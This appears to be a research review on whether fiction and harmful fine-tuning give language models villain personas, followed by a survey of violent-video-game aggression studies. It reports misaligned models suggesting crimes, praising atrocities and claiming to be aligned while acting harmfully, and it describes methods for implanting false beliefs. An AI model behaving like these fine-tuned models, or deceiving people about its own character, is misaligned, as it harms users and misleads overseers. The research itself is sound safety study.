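The evil direction reached roughly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while a direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. If 1.9% of Olmo 3's web text is creative writing, as in the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, the model had by then been trained on about 170 million tokens of creative writing, or the length of well over a thousand novels. It had also been trained on far more news, argument and abuse, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

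The early direction only roughly matched the final one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction. The kind of evil the model portrayed also changed, with cruelty for pleasure becoming more common early in training. More villain fiction might therefore refine a model's idea of a villain long after the idea first forms.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the direction from narrated scenes instead of descriptions of Alex. When they added it to the base model's activity during dialogue, the model's lines scored about 25 points higher on a 100-point scale of evil, up from about 1. The model thus represents a villain's actions in a story and a villain's speech in similar ways. This weakens the argument that signs of fiction confine villainous behavior to stories, although the researchers transferred the pattern to dialogue themselves.

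The early direction still works after Olmo 3's post-training, but training on pairs of better and worse answers weakened its effect. Training on example conversations did not weaken it, and the final reward-based stage had little further effect. In Apertus, another open model, evil directions from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained version, although those for impoliteness and flattery mostly still worked. Post-training can therefore reduce an early villain pattern's influence on the Assistant more in some models than in others.

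### Is it really a change of character?

Nadaf gives some of the most direct evidence that emergent misalignment works through a character the model already has. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the same answers twice, with the speaker described as dangerously reckless in one instruction and careful in the other. Because the answers were identical, the difference in internal activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while blocking the directions that made up this difference. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the "reckless speaker" directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

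However, the blocked model did not learn to give the harmful advice either, so it may have lost the ability to represent a bad adviser at all. The original model had also already gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show that the character came from pretraining. Nadaf also tried a milder method that restricted which changes fine-tuning could make, but it reduced misalignment only slightly and made the model much worse at portraying a capable wrongdoer on request. In this model, at least, it was hard to weaken the disposition without damaging the knowledge.

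Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model acquires an evil persona. They think it generalises from its training examples to similar questions, as models do with any other data. To test this, they took 822 questions from real chatbot users and measured how far each one was from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal activity:

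distance = 1 − cosine similarity(question, average of the training examples)

After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the questions closest to the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. This is impressive because the distances were available before any harmful training. But the correlation probably overstates how well the method predicts single answers, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest. With the three sets of harmful advice, the closest questions were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. That wasn't true of insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

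The format of the training examples also mattered. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. If the model learned only what kind of person gives such answers, the format should matter less.

They also compared fine-tuned models with models that they had only instructed to be evil, reasoning that the two should behave alike if fine-tuning gave a model an evil persona. On average, distance from the training examples predicted harm in the fine-tuned models but not in the instructed ones. But the results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was about −0.65 for fine-tuning and −0.66 for the evil instruction, while in Gemma 3 it was −0.84 and +0.69, respectively. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the two always differ.

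These results are evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but the persona account doesn't require one. In the mixture of personas described earlier, a villain's weight depends on the context, so training on harmful medical advice could raise it most in conversations that resemble requests for medical advice. Distance from the training data would then predict where the villain appears. The idea of a bad character also explains why a model trained on bad car advice would suggest robbing a bank, which distance alone doesn't explain.

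A stronger challenge is that misaligned models may not all share the same character. In Olmo, the internal directions for misalignment from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. Nadaf found more overlap between code and the other subjects, but measured how the original model represents a reckless speaker, not what fine-tuning changed. The most likely explanation for these differing results is that models have several bad characters and different training brings out different ones. Consistent with this, Vetter and colleagues found that the three strongest features in Gemma 2 each produced a distinct kind of misbehaviour, including declarations of godlike power and lectures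 on gender roles.

Some explanations of misbehaviour in models don't involve a villain character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that general misbehaviour is easier to reach through training than misbehaviour confined to one subject. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) made models give more dangerous safety advice by training them on accurate descriptions of risky behaviour, such as animals jumping from cliffs. If adventure stories have the same effect, a model could learn recklessness from their heroes.

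Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Fine-tuning on secure code also raised the share, to 48%, so only part of the change came from the harmful content. A model that is worse at separating characters might let a villain's traits into the Assistant even if its representation of the villain had not become stronger.

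Misaligned models don't always describe themselves as villains. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models acted harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others acted harmfully but described themselves as aligned. The second group could still have taken on a villain persona, since a deceitful character would also claim to be honest, but a model's description of itself is poor evidence of which character it has become.

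## Whether a model that plays a character comes to believe it

Some researchers test what a model treats as true instead of relying on its description of itself. A model speaking as Charles Darwin may say that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, as scientists in Darwin's day believed. It could be reciting Darwin's view while still representing it as false, or playing Darwin could have changed what it treats as true. Experiments suggest that a model playing a part is mostly reciting, though thorough character training and harmful fine-tuning both have a larger effect on what it treats as true. Labelling a document as false or fictional does surprisingly little to stop a model from absorbing its claims.

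### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied 15 characters. Ten were historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Niccolò Machiavelli, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they had a language model write 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 the character would have rejected. The two sets cover similar topics, so a difference in results between them should reflect the character's views rather than a general readiness to accept falsehoods.

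They produced the characters in four ways, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a prompt describing the character. Another used up to 32 biographical questions and answers that hinted at who was speaking. The third was fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. The most thorough, Open Character Training, first trains a model to prefer answers that fit a description of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself.

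To see what the model represented as true, they trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements. A probe's raw scores have no natural zero, so they rescaled them:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here, s is a statement's raw score, F is the average for false statements and T is the average for true ones. A typical falsehood therefore scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. A score of 0.5 is halfway between the two, but it doesn't mean the model assigns the statement a 50% probability of being true.

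Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the score of the characters' false beliefs only from about 0.38 to 0.43. Statements that were true both in the character's time and today scored 0.86. The false beliefs started well above a typical falsehood, presumably because they are plausible enough to have once convinced educated people.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model would stand by these beliefs. They had it assert a claim in character, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table compares two kinds of character training with fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment.

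| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | False claims defended | False claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model gave the character's identity 98% of the time when asked about things like its name and birthplace, so a failure to take on the role doesn't explain the low result in the first row. It also defended 65% of the character's true beliefs, so it wasn't simply giving in to any challenge. It often withdrew a false claim while staying in character, as the real Darwin might have done if a colleague had objected.

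Prompts alone also left the model's representation of the facts largely intact, with a small selective effect. They lowered the probe's raw scores for every kind of statement, even simple truths, but least for falsehoods that the character believed.

Open Character Training had a larger effect. The resulting models also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The pattern was weaker in the smaller Qwen 3 8B, which defended 42% of the characters' false beliefs after this training and 17% after fine-tuning on in-character answers.

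### Why harmful training goes deeper

The last row of the table covers different claims from the other two. The rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The 56% covers 390 false claims in 13 categories, some of them neutral. The result is still striking, because medical advice has little to do with the history of atrocities. The misaligned model defended only 35% of true claims, a lower rate than for false ones. Models without the harmful training defended true claims more often than false ones.

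The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues trained other models to play characters on as many examples as the misaligned models had received, and these models still adopted their characters' beliefs to a lesser extent. They suggest that a model already contains Darwin as a role, so fine-tuning only has to select it, while harmful training changes what the model associates with harm, authority and truth.

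This seems to conflict with the evidence that emergent misalignment also draws on characters the model already has. Both findings could hold if the effect depends on whose voice the model learns to use. The in-character examples appear to have come with a prompt naming the character, which explains his odd opinions much as an inoculation prompt explains bad behaviour. The bad medical advice came with no such explanation, so the model may have been more likely to treat it as the Assistant's own. If so, training a model to give a murderer's answers as the Assistant could change its beliefs a lot, while asking it to play a murderer should change them little.

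A model can also come to treat a premise in its prompt as true, rather than as a pretence. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a prompt stating the fact. They then gave the model prompts with new false facts. On simple questions, it acted on these facts without mentioning the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model.

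When the original model processed a false fact from its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in its internal activity. In the trained model, those words were about as rare as they were for true facts. But the trained model gave up its new beliefs under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact. Training a model on enough elaborate roleplay might similarly teach it to take the premises of a scene more seriously, although this experiment used factual claims, not characters.

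### What a truth probe can and cannot show

A truth probe finds a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. That direction might partly track something else, such as how plausible a statement sounds or how likely it is to appear in print. The conversations provide some independent support for the probe. For a typical character, the model defended about 27% of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation above average and 7% of those one standard deviation below. But the average correlation was only 0.21, so a probe score is a poor guide to whether the model will defend any single claim.

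Training can also change the truth direction. In the misaligned Llama model, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the original. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. The original probe showed an equal or larger effect of harmful training, so the effect was not caused by switching to new probes.

The 0.12 for Open Character Training is less certain. The researchers describe it in one place as a rise in the truth score and in another as a rise relative to falsehoods that the character would have rejected. They also measured it at a layer where their original probe did no better than chance on chat-formatted text. At the deeper layer they preferred, the relative change was 0.20 after Open Character Training and slightly below zero after fine-tuning on in-character answers. Open Character Training therefore still produced the larger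 rise, but the size of the gap depends on the measure.

A model could also adopt a character's values without changing its factual beliefs. A poisoner and a doctor agree about what arsenic does to the body, so a model could pick up the poisoner's willingness to use it without any change in its truth scores. The main results concern historical characters, few of them villains, whose false beliefs are mostly about subjects such as science and history. The study also includes fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and the wizard Saruman, but the statements for this set are facts about invented worlds, such as the Force binding the galaxy together in *Star Wars*. The study therefore gives good evidence that playing a character leaves factual beliefs mostly unchanged, but much weaker evidence about values.

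### When a well-behaved model plays a villain

A model's own dispositions get in the way when it plays a villain, even though it should be able to play one without sharing his aims if it can play Darwin without sharing his beliefs. *Too Good to be Bad* introduced the Moral RolePlay benchmark, which sorts characters into four levels, from moral paragons to pure villains, and tests models on a balanced selection. The paper also described the characters with 77 traits to identify which qualities made characters hard to play.

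The models portrayed characters less faithfully with each step down the moral scale. The largest drop came with the step to egoists, characters who put themselves first, rather than to outright villains. Models struggled most with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression. A model's general quality as a chatbot poorly predicted how well it played villains, and models with strong safety training did particularly badly.

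One explanation is that safety training suppresses the behaviour a convincing villain needs. Models had the most trouble with traits that developers train the Assistant to avoid, and even otherwise capable models failed. But deceit is also harder to write than anger, because the writer has to keep track of what each character knows and wrongly believes. The models also differ in many ways besides safety training, so a better test would compare the same model before and after it.

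If the explanation is right, a chatbot that portrays Iago badly is poor evidence that its training data contained few villains or that it failed to understand them. It may know how Iago manipulates Othello but not be disposed to write him that way. Its ability to recognise manipulation is a fairer measure of what it knows, because safety training does not discourage it from doing that well.

### When harmful training blurs the characters

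Training a model to behave worse doesn't necessarily make it better at playing characters. Costa and Vicente found that a misaligned GPT-4o gave far more extreme answers to a moral questionnaire when playing 100 different people, and they found the same tendency in three other models. They propose that harmful training damages the mechanisms a model uses to represent characters and keep them distinct, and they call this persona-model collapse. It could happen with or without the Assistant shifting towards a darker character.

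Their other main evidence is that the characters became less consistent. They asked each character each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied. The consistency score fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code. It also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning in general, not from the harmful content.

The harmful content seems to have made the inconsistencies larger. When answers varied after training on secure code, they usually differed by only one point on the six-point scale. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's answers to the same question in the same role differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after secure code and none before fine-tuning. With a difference that large, a character played by GPT-4o might strongly value loyalty in one answer and dismiss it in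 the next.

The models had not simply become less capable. None of the four showed a clear loss on a broad test of knowledge, and the misaligned GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple task that also required a one-number answer. Costa and Vicente also measured the internal activity that 1,000 character descriptions produced in one Qwen model. This activity varied along fewer directions in the version trained on insecure code than in the original or the version trained on secure code, and the difference was clearest in the final layers.

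"Collapse" may still be too strong a word. After the harmful training, the characters' average answers differed more from one another, by 70% on one measure, whereas we would expect them to differ less if the characters were merging into one. A model that exaggerates every opinion and sometimes loses track of the role would also fit the results. Either way, a model that has become more malicious may be worse at portraying a particular malicious person, so good villain writing is not a sign of a bad disposition.

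### Labels that models ignore

A role signals to the model that its words belong to someone else. A label on a training document could similarly signal that a story should not be taken as fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not*, as part of a study of implanted beliefs. For each false claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that presented the claim as true. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

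They judged the depth of a belief by whether the model used it in related tasks, whether it held up under challenge, and whether the model represented it internally the way it represents true claims. By these measures, the documents often produced deep beliefs, but telling a model in its prompt to pretend a claim was true did not. The prompted model went along with the claim in ordinary conversation but dropped it more readily when told to examine its reasoning, much like the models playing Darwin.

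Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. These notices weakened the most absurd beliefs, such as the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly, the model could easily use the notice to identify a document as false, but it did not apply the notice while learning.

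An instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true did work as a label. The researchers turned the documents into chats and added this instruction. When they removed it after training, the model no longer held the beliefs. They think the instruction brought out a separate role, and that training changed this role but not the truthful Assistant.

Another possible reason, suggested by inoculation prompting, is that the instruction made the false claims predictable and so left less to learn. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the longer notices also summarised the false story and still failed. The format mattered too, since the same instruction to pretend reduced belief but didn't reliably prevent it when placed at the top of ordinary documents. A novel in a pretraining corpus is an ordinary document, and it usually carries no instruction to pretend.

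*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) tested labels that explicitly described a document's contents as imaginary. Penman fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about four subjects: a story that the singer Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024, an invented dentist in Portland, 24 invented novelists, and 50 other invented things. The table shows how often the models treated the claims as false when asked about them.

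| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Labels before and after the text | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| No label, with Penman's correction | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The labels made almost no difference. Penman suggests this may be because a label is short compared with the document it describes. Training rewards a model for predicting every word, and most of the words support the claim.

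Penman's correction changes the learning process instead of the text. During training, a signal called the gradient gives the adjustment for each of the model's parameters. A small added network alters this signal so that the model learns the documents' contents as fiction. Penman trained the network to make the model answer like a copy that had been told in its prompt that the documents were fictional. The network then worked on new documents without measurably harming the model's other knowledge. But Penman has tested it only on one fairly small model, and only with a light form of fine-tuning.

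These scores may overstate how much the models believed. A model counted as having absorbed a claim if it added details consistent with it, such as opening hours for the dentist. But people can also answer questions about fiction this way without believing it, as when someone gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street without adding that he never existed. This explanation fits the Sheeran story less well, because the story concerns a real person and a real race.

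Naming a fiction writer would be closer than a disclaimer to how novels are labeled. In an informal forum post, gabeorosan reported that attributing a text to a well-known fiction writer weakened a model's false belief more than a plain denial did. After a commenter questioned the result, gabeorosan agreed that it was largely due to differences in wording. There is no solid evidence yet that an author's name works better than a disclaimer.

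### Why models still know that Harry Potter is fictional

A model trained on the internet doesn't treat Hogwarts as a real school, which suggests that it picks up on at least some signs that a text is fiction. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked Qwen3-14B whether various people and things were real or fictional. The model gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, the android maker in *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance.

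The model's knowledge of what is fictional was fragile. Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned it on synthetic documents about AI systems with unusual habits. The documents presented invented companies and people as real. After this training, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation 53%, an effect they call reality drift, although the documents were not about either one.

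The drift was smaller when they trained a base model on the documents and then added the resulting weight changes to the finished Assistant. The probability it assigned to Harry Potter being real then rose only to 25%. So some of the drift comes from training an existing Assistant, which is also how Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs. Because models train on most novels before post-training, these experiments probably exaggerate how much ordinary fiction confuses them.

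A marker at the start of each document also helped, even though it didn't describe the contents as false. It cut the average probability that the model gave to fictional things being real from 52% to 26%, and it weakened the habits that the documents were supposed to teach. Sutradhar and Roger found a similar effect with the same kind of test. Their model learned each false claim after a prompt stating it, and it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones. Models trained on documents without such prompts lost that ability. A cue can therefore limit how far a document's contents spread, even when it doesn't stop the model from learning them.

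Models can also learn during training which cues mark reliable text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people meaningless code names and fine-tuned a model on statements linking the names to the people. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters. Statements with the first string agreed with the other training examples, while those with the second contradicted them. When later trained on new statements, the model absorbed more from those with the first string. The effect was small but stronger in larger models.

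Pretraining gives models similar experience with fiction on a much larger scale. Reviews, encyclopedias and interviews with authors describe Harry Potter as a fictional character, and newspapers don't report events from the books as news. A disclaimer that appears only during fine-tuning lacks this support from other text. This may be why models keep famous fiction separate from fact but treat a false document as true even when it has a warning at the top, though no experiment has tested this explanation on real novels.

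Even if it is correct, it applies only to claims about the world, not to ways of behaving. Other text can show a model that Hannibal Lecter never existed, but that doesn't contradict the way he treats people who are rude to him. A model could therefore know that a villain is invented and still learn from how he behaves, as the spread of sabotage in *Story Imprinting* suggests.

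## Whether violent media makes people more aggressive

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether violent video games change players' behaviour, even though players know the killing is invented. Most estimates of the effect on everyday aggression are small, and in the more careful studies the effect is often indistinguishable from zero. This research is mostly about games and films, not novels. It is still a useful comparison for language models, because psychologists have measured what people do separately from what they think about, and have compared watching a villain with playing one.

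### What an effect of 0.1 means

Psychologists often report the link between violent media and aggression as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Suppose 100 teenagers play violent games, 100 don't, and half of the 200 get into a fight during the year. If r is 0.1, 55 of the players and 45 of the others get into a fight. If r is 0.06, the numbers are 53 and 47.

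Squaring the correlation coefficient, r, gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in another, so an r of 0.1 corresponds to 1%. Scientific American made this point about an estimate of 0.08, by which violent games would account for less than 1% of the differences in aggression between young people.

Researchers who think such effects matter reply that small changes add up across a population. Suppose aggression scores follow a bell curve, and violent games raise every child's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of children more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 2.3% to 2.9%, or roughly 6,000 more very aggressive children per million. This argument assumes that the effect is real, but a correlation this small could also come from a flaw in how a study measured gaming or aggression.

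Small effects are also hard to detect. A study needs about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, and about 2,200 for one of 0.06. Most laboratory experiments have far fewer participants.

### Laboratory experiments

Many of these experiments test the General Aggression Model. As *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression* (2025) explains, this theory holds that violent media affects people through their thoughts, feelings and arousal. The theory predicts that repeated exposure turns the short-term effects into lasting ones.

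In a typical experiment, students play either a violent or a non-violent game for about 15 minutes and then get a chance to hurt someone. Researchers can't allow real violence, so they use substitutes. In the noise-blast task, a student tries to press a button faster than an opponent, who is usually fictitious, and chooses how loud a noise the loser will hear. In the hot-sauce task, the student decides how much chilli sauce another person has to eat.

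Critics doubt that these tasks measure aggression as most people understand it, because the experimenter has invited the student to do something unpleasant and nobody will hit back. A student who has just spent fifteen minutes shooting people in a game may also guess what the experiment is about. Researchers can also choose whether to score the blasts by loudness, length or some combination. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, argue that this kind of freedom lets researchers reanalyse their results until they find what they expected.

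Some tests measure thoughts instead of actions. For example, a student may complete the fragment "KI_ _" as "kill" or "kiss". Someone who writes "kill" is thinking about violence, which is closer to knowledge than to a disposition to hurt anyone.

A shooting game may also be faster, harder or more competitive than the puzzle game researchers compare it with, and losing at a hard game is frustrating whatever it depicts. *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio* (Hilgard et al., 2019) therefore examined violence and difficulty as separate factors, and found that neither had a detectable effect on aggressive behaviour.

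Even a real effect in such an experiment might not last long. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, found that participants in earlier experiments played for four minutes to two hours, and that researchers usually tested them straight afterwards. They think most of the reported effects come from priming, in which violent content briefly brings aggressive thoughts to mind, and cite evidence that priming may fade within five minutes. Gelman (2018), a statistician, criticised a three-day experiment that was described as "long-term" in its title. Participants played again each day, so the experiment measured only immediate effects.

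### The case for an effect, and publication bias

The best-known case for an effect is a review by Anderson and colleagues (2010), *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior*. They combined experiments, one-time surveys, and longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. They concluded that violent games increase aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and reduce empathy and helpfulness. According to Kühn and colleagues, the average effect on aggressive behaviour in experiments was r = 0.18.

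The strongest part of this case is that different kinds of study agree. Experiments can show cause and effect, but they are artificial. Longitudinal studies observe real life, where other causes are hard to rule out. If both find a link, the weakness of one is less likely to explain the whole result. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* (Greitemeyer, 2019) adds that the typical effect is not large, so we should expect some studies to miss it, and a few null results don't refute the link.

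But small effects also make publication bias more damaging. If the true correlation is 0.06, an experiment with 100 people will usually find nothing statistically significant. To reach significance, the measured correlation has to be about 0.2, more than three times the true value. If journals publish mainly significant results, the published experiments will exaggerate the effect even when every researcher is honest.

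Anderson and colleagues found little sign of this bias. Hilgard later used newer statistical tests to check whether small studies in their data reported larger effects than big ones, a pattern that bias tends to produce. According to *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments*, a summary of this work, bias appeared to have badly inflated the effects on aggressive feelings and behaviour. The pattern was present even in the behaviour experiments that Anderson and colleagues had classed as the best.

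Ferguson and Kilburn, in *Much Ado About Nothing*, raised a different objection to the 2010 review. They cited earlier reviews that focused on the measures closest to serious aggression and found little evidence of a link to violent media. Differences in noise blasts may be of little use for predicting who will attack someone.

### Studies that follow children over time

*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) avoided some of these problems by looking only at physical aggression over time. It combined 24 studies of more than 17,000 young people, which measured violent gaming first and aggression three months to four years later. Physical aggression included, for example, fighting at school and hitting someone outside the family (Fortune, 2018).

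Every estimate controlled for how aggressive the young people were at the start. Someone whose violent gaming was one standard deviation above average later scored about 0.106 standard deviations higher on aggression than that starting level would predict. When Prescott and colleagues added every other available control variable, the figure fell to 0.078. They found no evidence of publication bias, so Hilgard's objection to the experiments doesn't obviously apply to these studies.

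Drummond and colleagues then reviewed 28 longitudinal samples totaling about 21,000 young people, including several newer studies. They preregistered their analysis, publishing the plan in advance to make it harder to choose methods that give a preferred result. They also found no publication bias, and their overall estimate was r = 0.059. For the ten studies that followed the most good research practices, the estimate was 0.012, which they could not distinguish from zero.

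Their comparisons suggest that the way a study measured games and aggression made a large difference:

| Feature of the study | Effect with it | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised measure of aggression | 0.026 | 0.113 |
| Measure of aggression validated against clinical outcomes | −0.005 | 0.070 |
| Independent ratings of how violent the games were | 0.028 | 0.079 |
| Cites at least one study with conflicting results | 0.032 | 0.114 |

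A plausible explanation for the third row is that when the same teenager reports both how violent a game is and how often they fight, a tendency to exaggerate will link the two answers. Drummond and colleagues included the last comparison as a sign of what researchers expected to find. Researchers who cite only supporting studies may be more likely, perhaps without realising it, to analyse their data in ways that favour an effect.

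The comparisons are not conclusive. The features overlap, since studies with better measures also tended to cite conflicting work. Only five samples, totalling 2,920 young people, used a clinically validated measure, and such measures may miss the milder aggression that games could affect. The figure of 0.012 comes from an exploratory analysis that was not in the plan Drummond and colleagues had published. Ferguson, one of the three, had also long been a prominent sceptic, and researchers' expectations seem to predict their results in this field.

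Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in studies with longer gaps between measurements. If violent games gradually made children more aggressive, we might expect larger effects over longer gaps. This weakens the argument that small effects matter because they build up within each person, although small effects could still matter across a large population.

### How much the reviews disagree

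Ferguson's 2015 review combined 101 studies of children and adolescents and found a correlation of r = 0.06 between violent games and aggression. Markey (2015), in *Finding the Middle Ground in Violent Video Game Research*, called the review convincing evidence that violent games have almost no effect on children's aggression. Yet 0.06 is close to the 0.078 that Prescott and colleagues reported as a significant effect.

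Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele reanalysed the rival reviews in 2019 and argued that they agree more than they seem to. They concluded that most of the effects pointed towards more aggression but were almost always quite small. Drummond and Sauer (2019), in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence*, objected that this treats the reviews as equally sound. If weak methods inflated the results of several reviews in the same way, their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the effect is real. Mathur and VanderWeele seem to be right about the numbers, but we can't tell from the numbers alone whether violent media or weak methods produced them.

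The two camps also disagree about how small an effect has to be before we can ignore it. Drummond and colleagues decided in advance that an effect below 0.1 would not count as evidence of a meaningful effect. One reviewer of their paper argued for a threshold of about 0.04 and another for about 0.2. Drummond and colleagues prefer a fairly high threshold because participants who guess the hypothesis or give joke answers can produce small correlations by themselves. They also mention what the psychologist Paul Meehl called the "crud factor", the tendency of almost all variables to correlate slightly with each other. With 20,000 participants, even a trivial correlation can be statistically significant.

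### What to control for

Boys play more violent games than girls and also get into more fights, so a study that ignored sex would find a link between violent games and fighting even if the games had no effect. A violent home could likewise lead a child both to fight and to play violent games. *Prospective Investigation of Video Game Use in Children and Subsequent Conduct Disorder* (Etchells, Gage and colleagues, 2016) describes a three-year study of children aged 10 to 14 that measured personality, family violence, delinquent friends and depression. The study found that violent games did not predict aggression.

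Researchers can also control for too much. If violent games lead a boy to make friends who are more aggressive, and those friends draw him into fights, a study that controls for his friends will hide part of the games' effect. People who believe in an effect therefore have some reason to prefer Prescott and colleagues' higher estimate. Drummond and colleagues found that the number of controls did not predict a study's result, but most of the studies already controlled for sex and earlier aggression, which limited the variation they could examine.

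Aggressive children may also choose violent games. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, a study of junior high school students in China, found that exposure and aggression each predicted the other. In people, then, violent stories and violent conduct are correlated partly because aggressive people choose violent stories.

A 2026 dispute shows how much still depends on such choices. David Lacko and colleagues had followed Czech adolescents from the age of 11, questioning them every six months for two years. They separated lasting differences between people from changes within the same person, and found little support for the General Aggression Model. Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data and disputed that conclusion. They objected, among other things, to scoring each participant by the most violent of up to three games, regardless of how long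 they played each one.

Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, tried several other scoring methods. Some results changed, but none of the methods consistently supported the theory. They also found errors in Teng and Bushman's reanalysis. For example, one participant had played games rated 2, 4 and 3, but the average was recorded as 4 instead of 3.

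Lacko and colleagues object more broadly that the theory doesn't predict how large its effects should be or when they should appear. Teng and Bushman suggested that the long-term effects had occurred before the study began. That is possible, and *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025) reports that boys who had seen violent television before starting school described themselves as more aggressive 11 years later. But parents who let a small child watch violent television may differ from other parents in ways that no study has measured. And if the theory can explain more aggression, no change or even less aggression, as Lacko and colleagues say its defenders allow, no result could count against it.

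### Preregistered and longer tests

Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, addressed several of these criticisms. They asked 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 what games they had recently played, used official ratings to measure how violent those games were, and asked the teenagers' carers about their aggressive behaviour over the past month. They preregistered their analysis and found no link between violent games and aggression. The study can't detect an effect that takes years to develop, but it shows that the expected correlation can disappear when one person reports the gaming and another reports the aggression.

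Kühn and colleagues ran an experiment that lasted much longer than most. They randomly assigned 90 adults who rarely played video games to play *Grand Theft Auto V*, a violent crime game, *The Sims 3*, a peaceful game about domestic life, or no game. Those assigned a game were asked to play it for at least half an hour a day for two months. All participants took tests of aggression, empathy and other traits before and after the two months, and again two months later.

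The *Grand Theft Auto* group played for about 35 hours on average. Kühn and colleagues ran 208 statistical tests comparing this group with the others. About ten significant results would be expected by chance. They found eight, and only three of those suggested harm. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

One of the eight shows why the comparison group matters. On a word-completion test, the aggression score rose from 0.11 to 0.19 in the *Grand Theft Auto* group, from 0.15 to 0.17 in the *Sims* group, and from 0.12 to 0.19 in the group that played nothing. The *Grand Theft Auto* group's rise doesn't look like an effect of violence, because the scores of people who played nothing rose by almost as much.

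With only 77 people left after two months, the experiment could reliably detect correlations of about 0.16 or more in any single test. It is therefore evidence against a lasting effect as large as the 0.18 from laboratory experiments, but it would probably not have detected one of 0.06. It also provides little evidence about children.

### Violent films and crime

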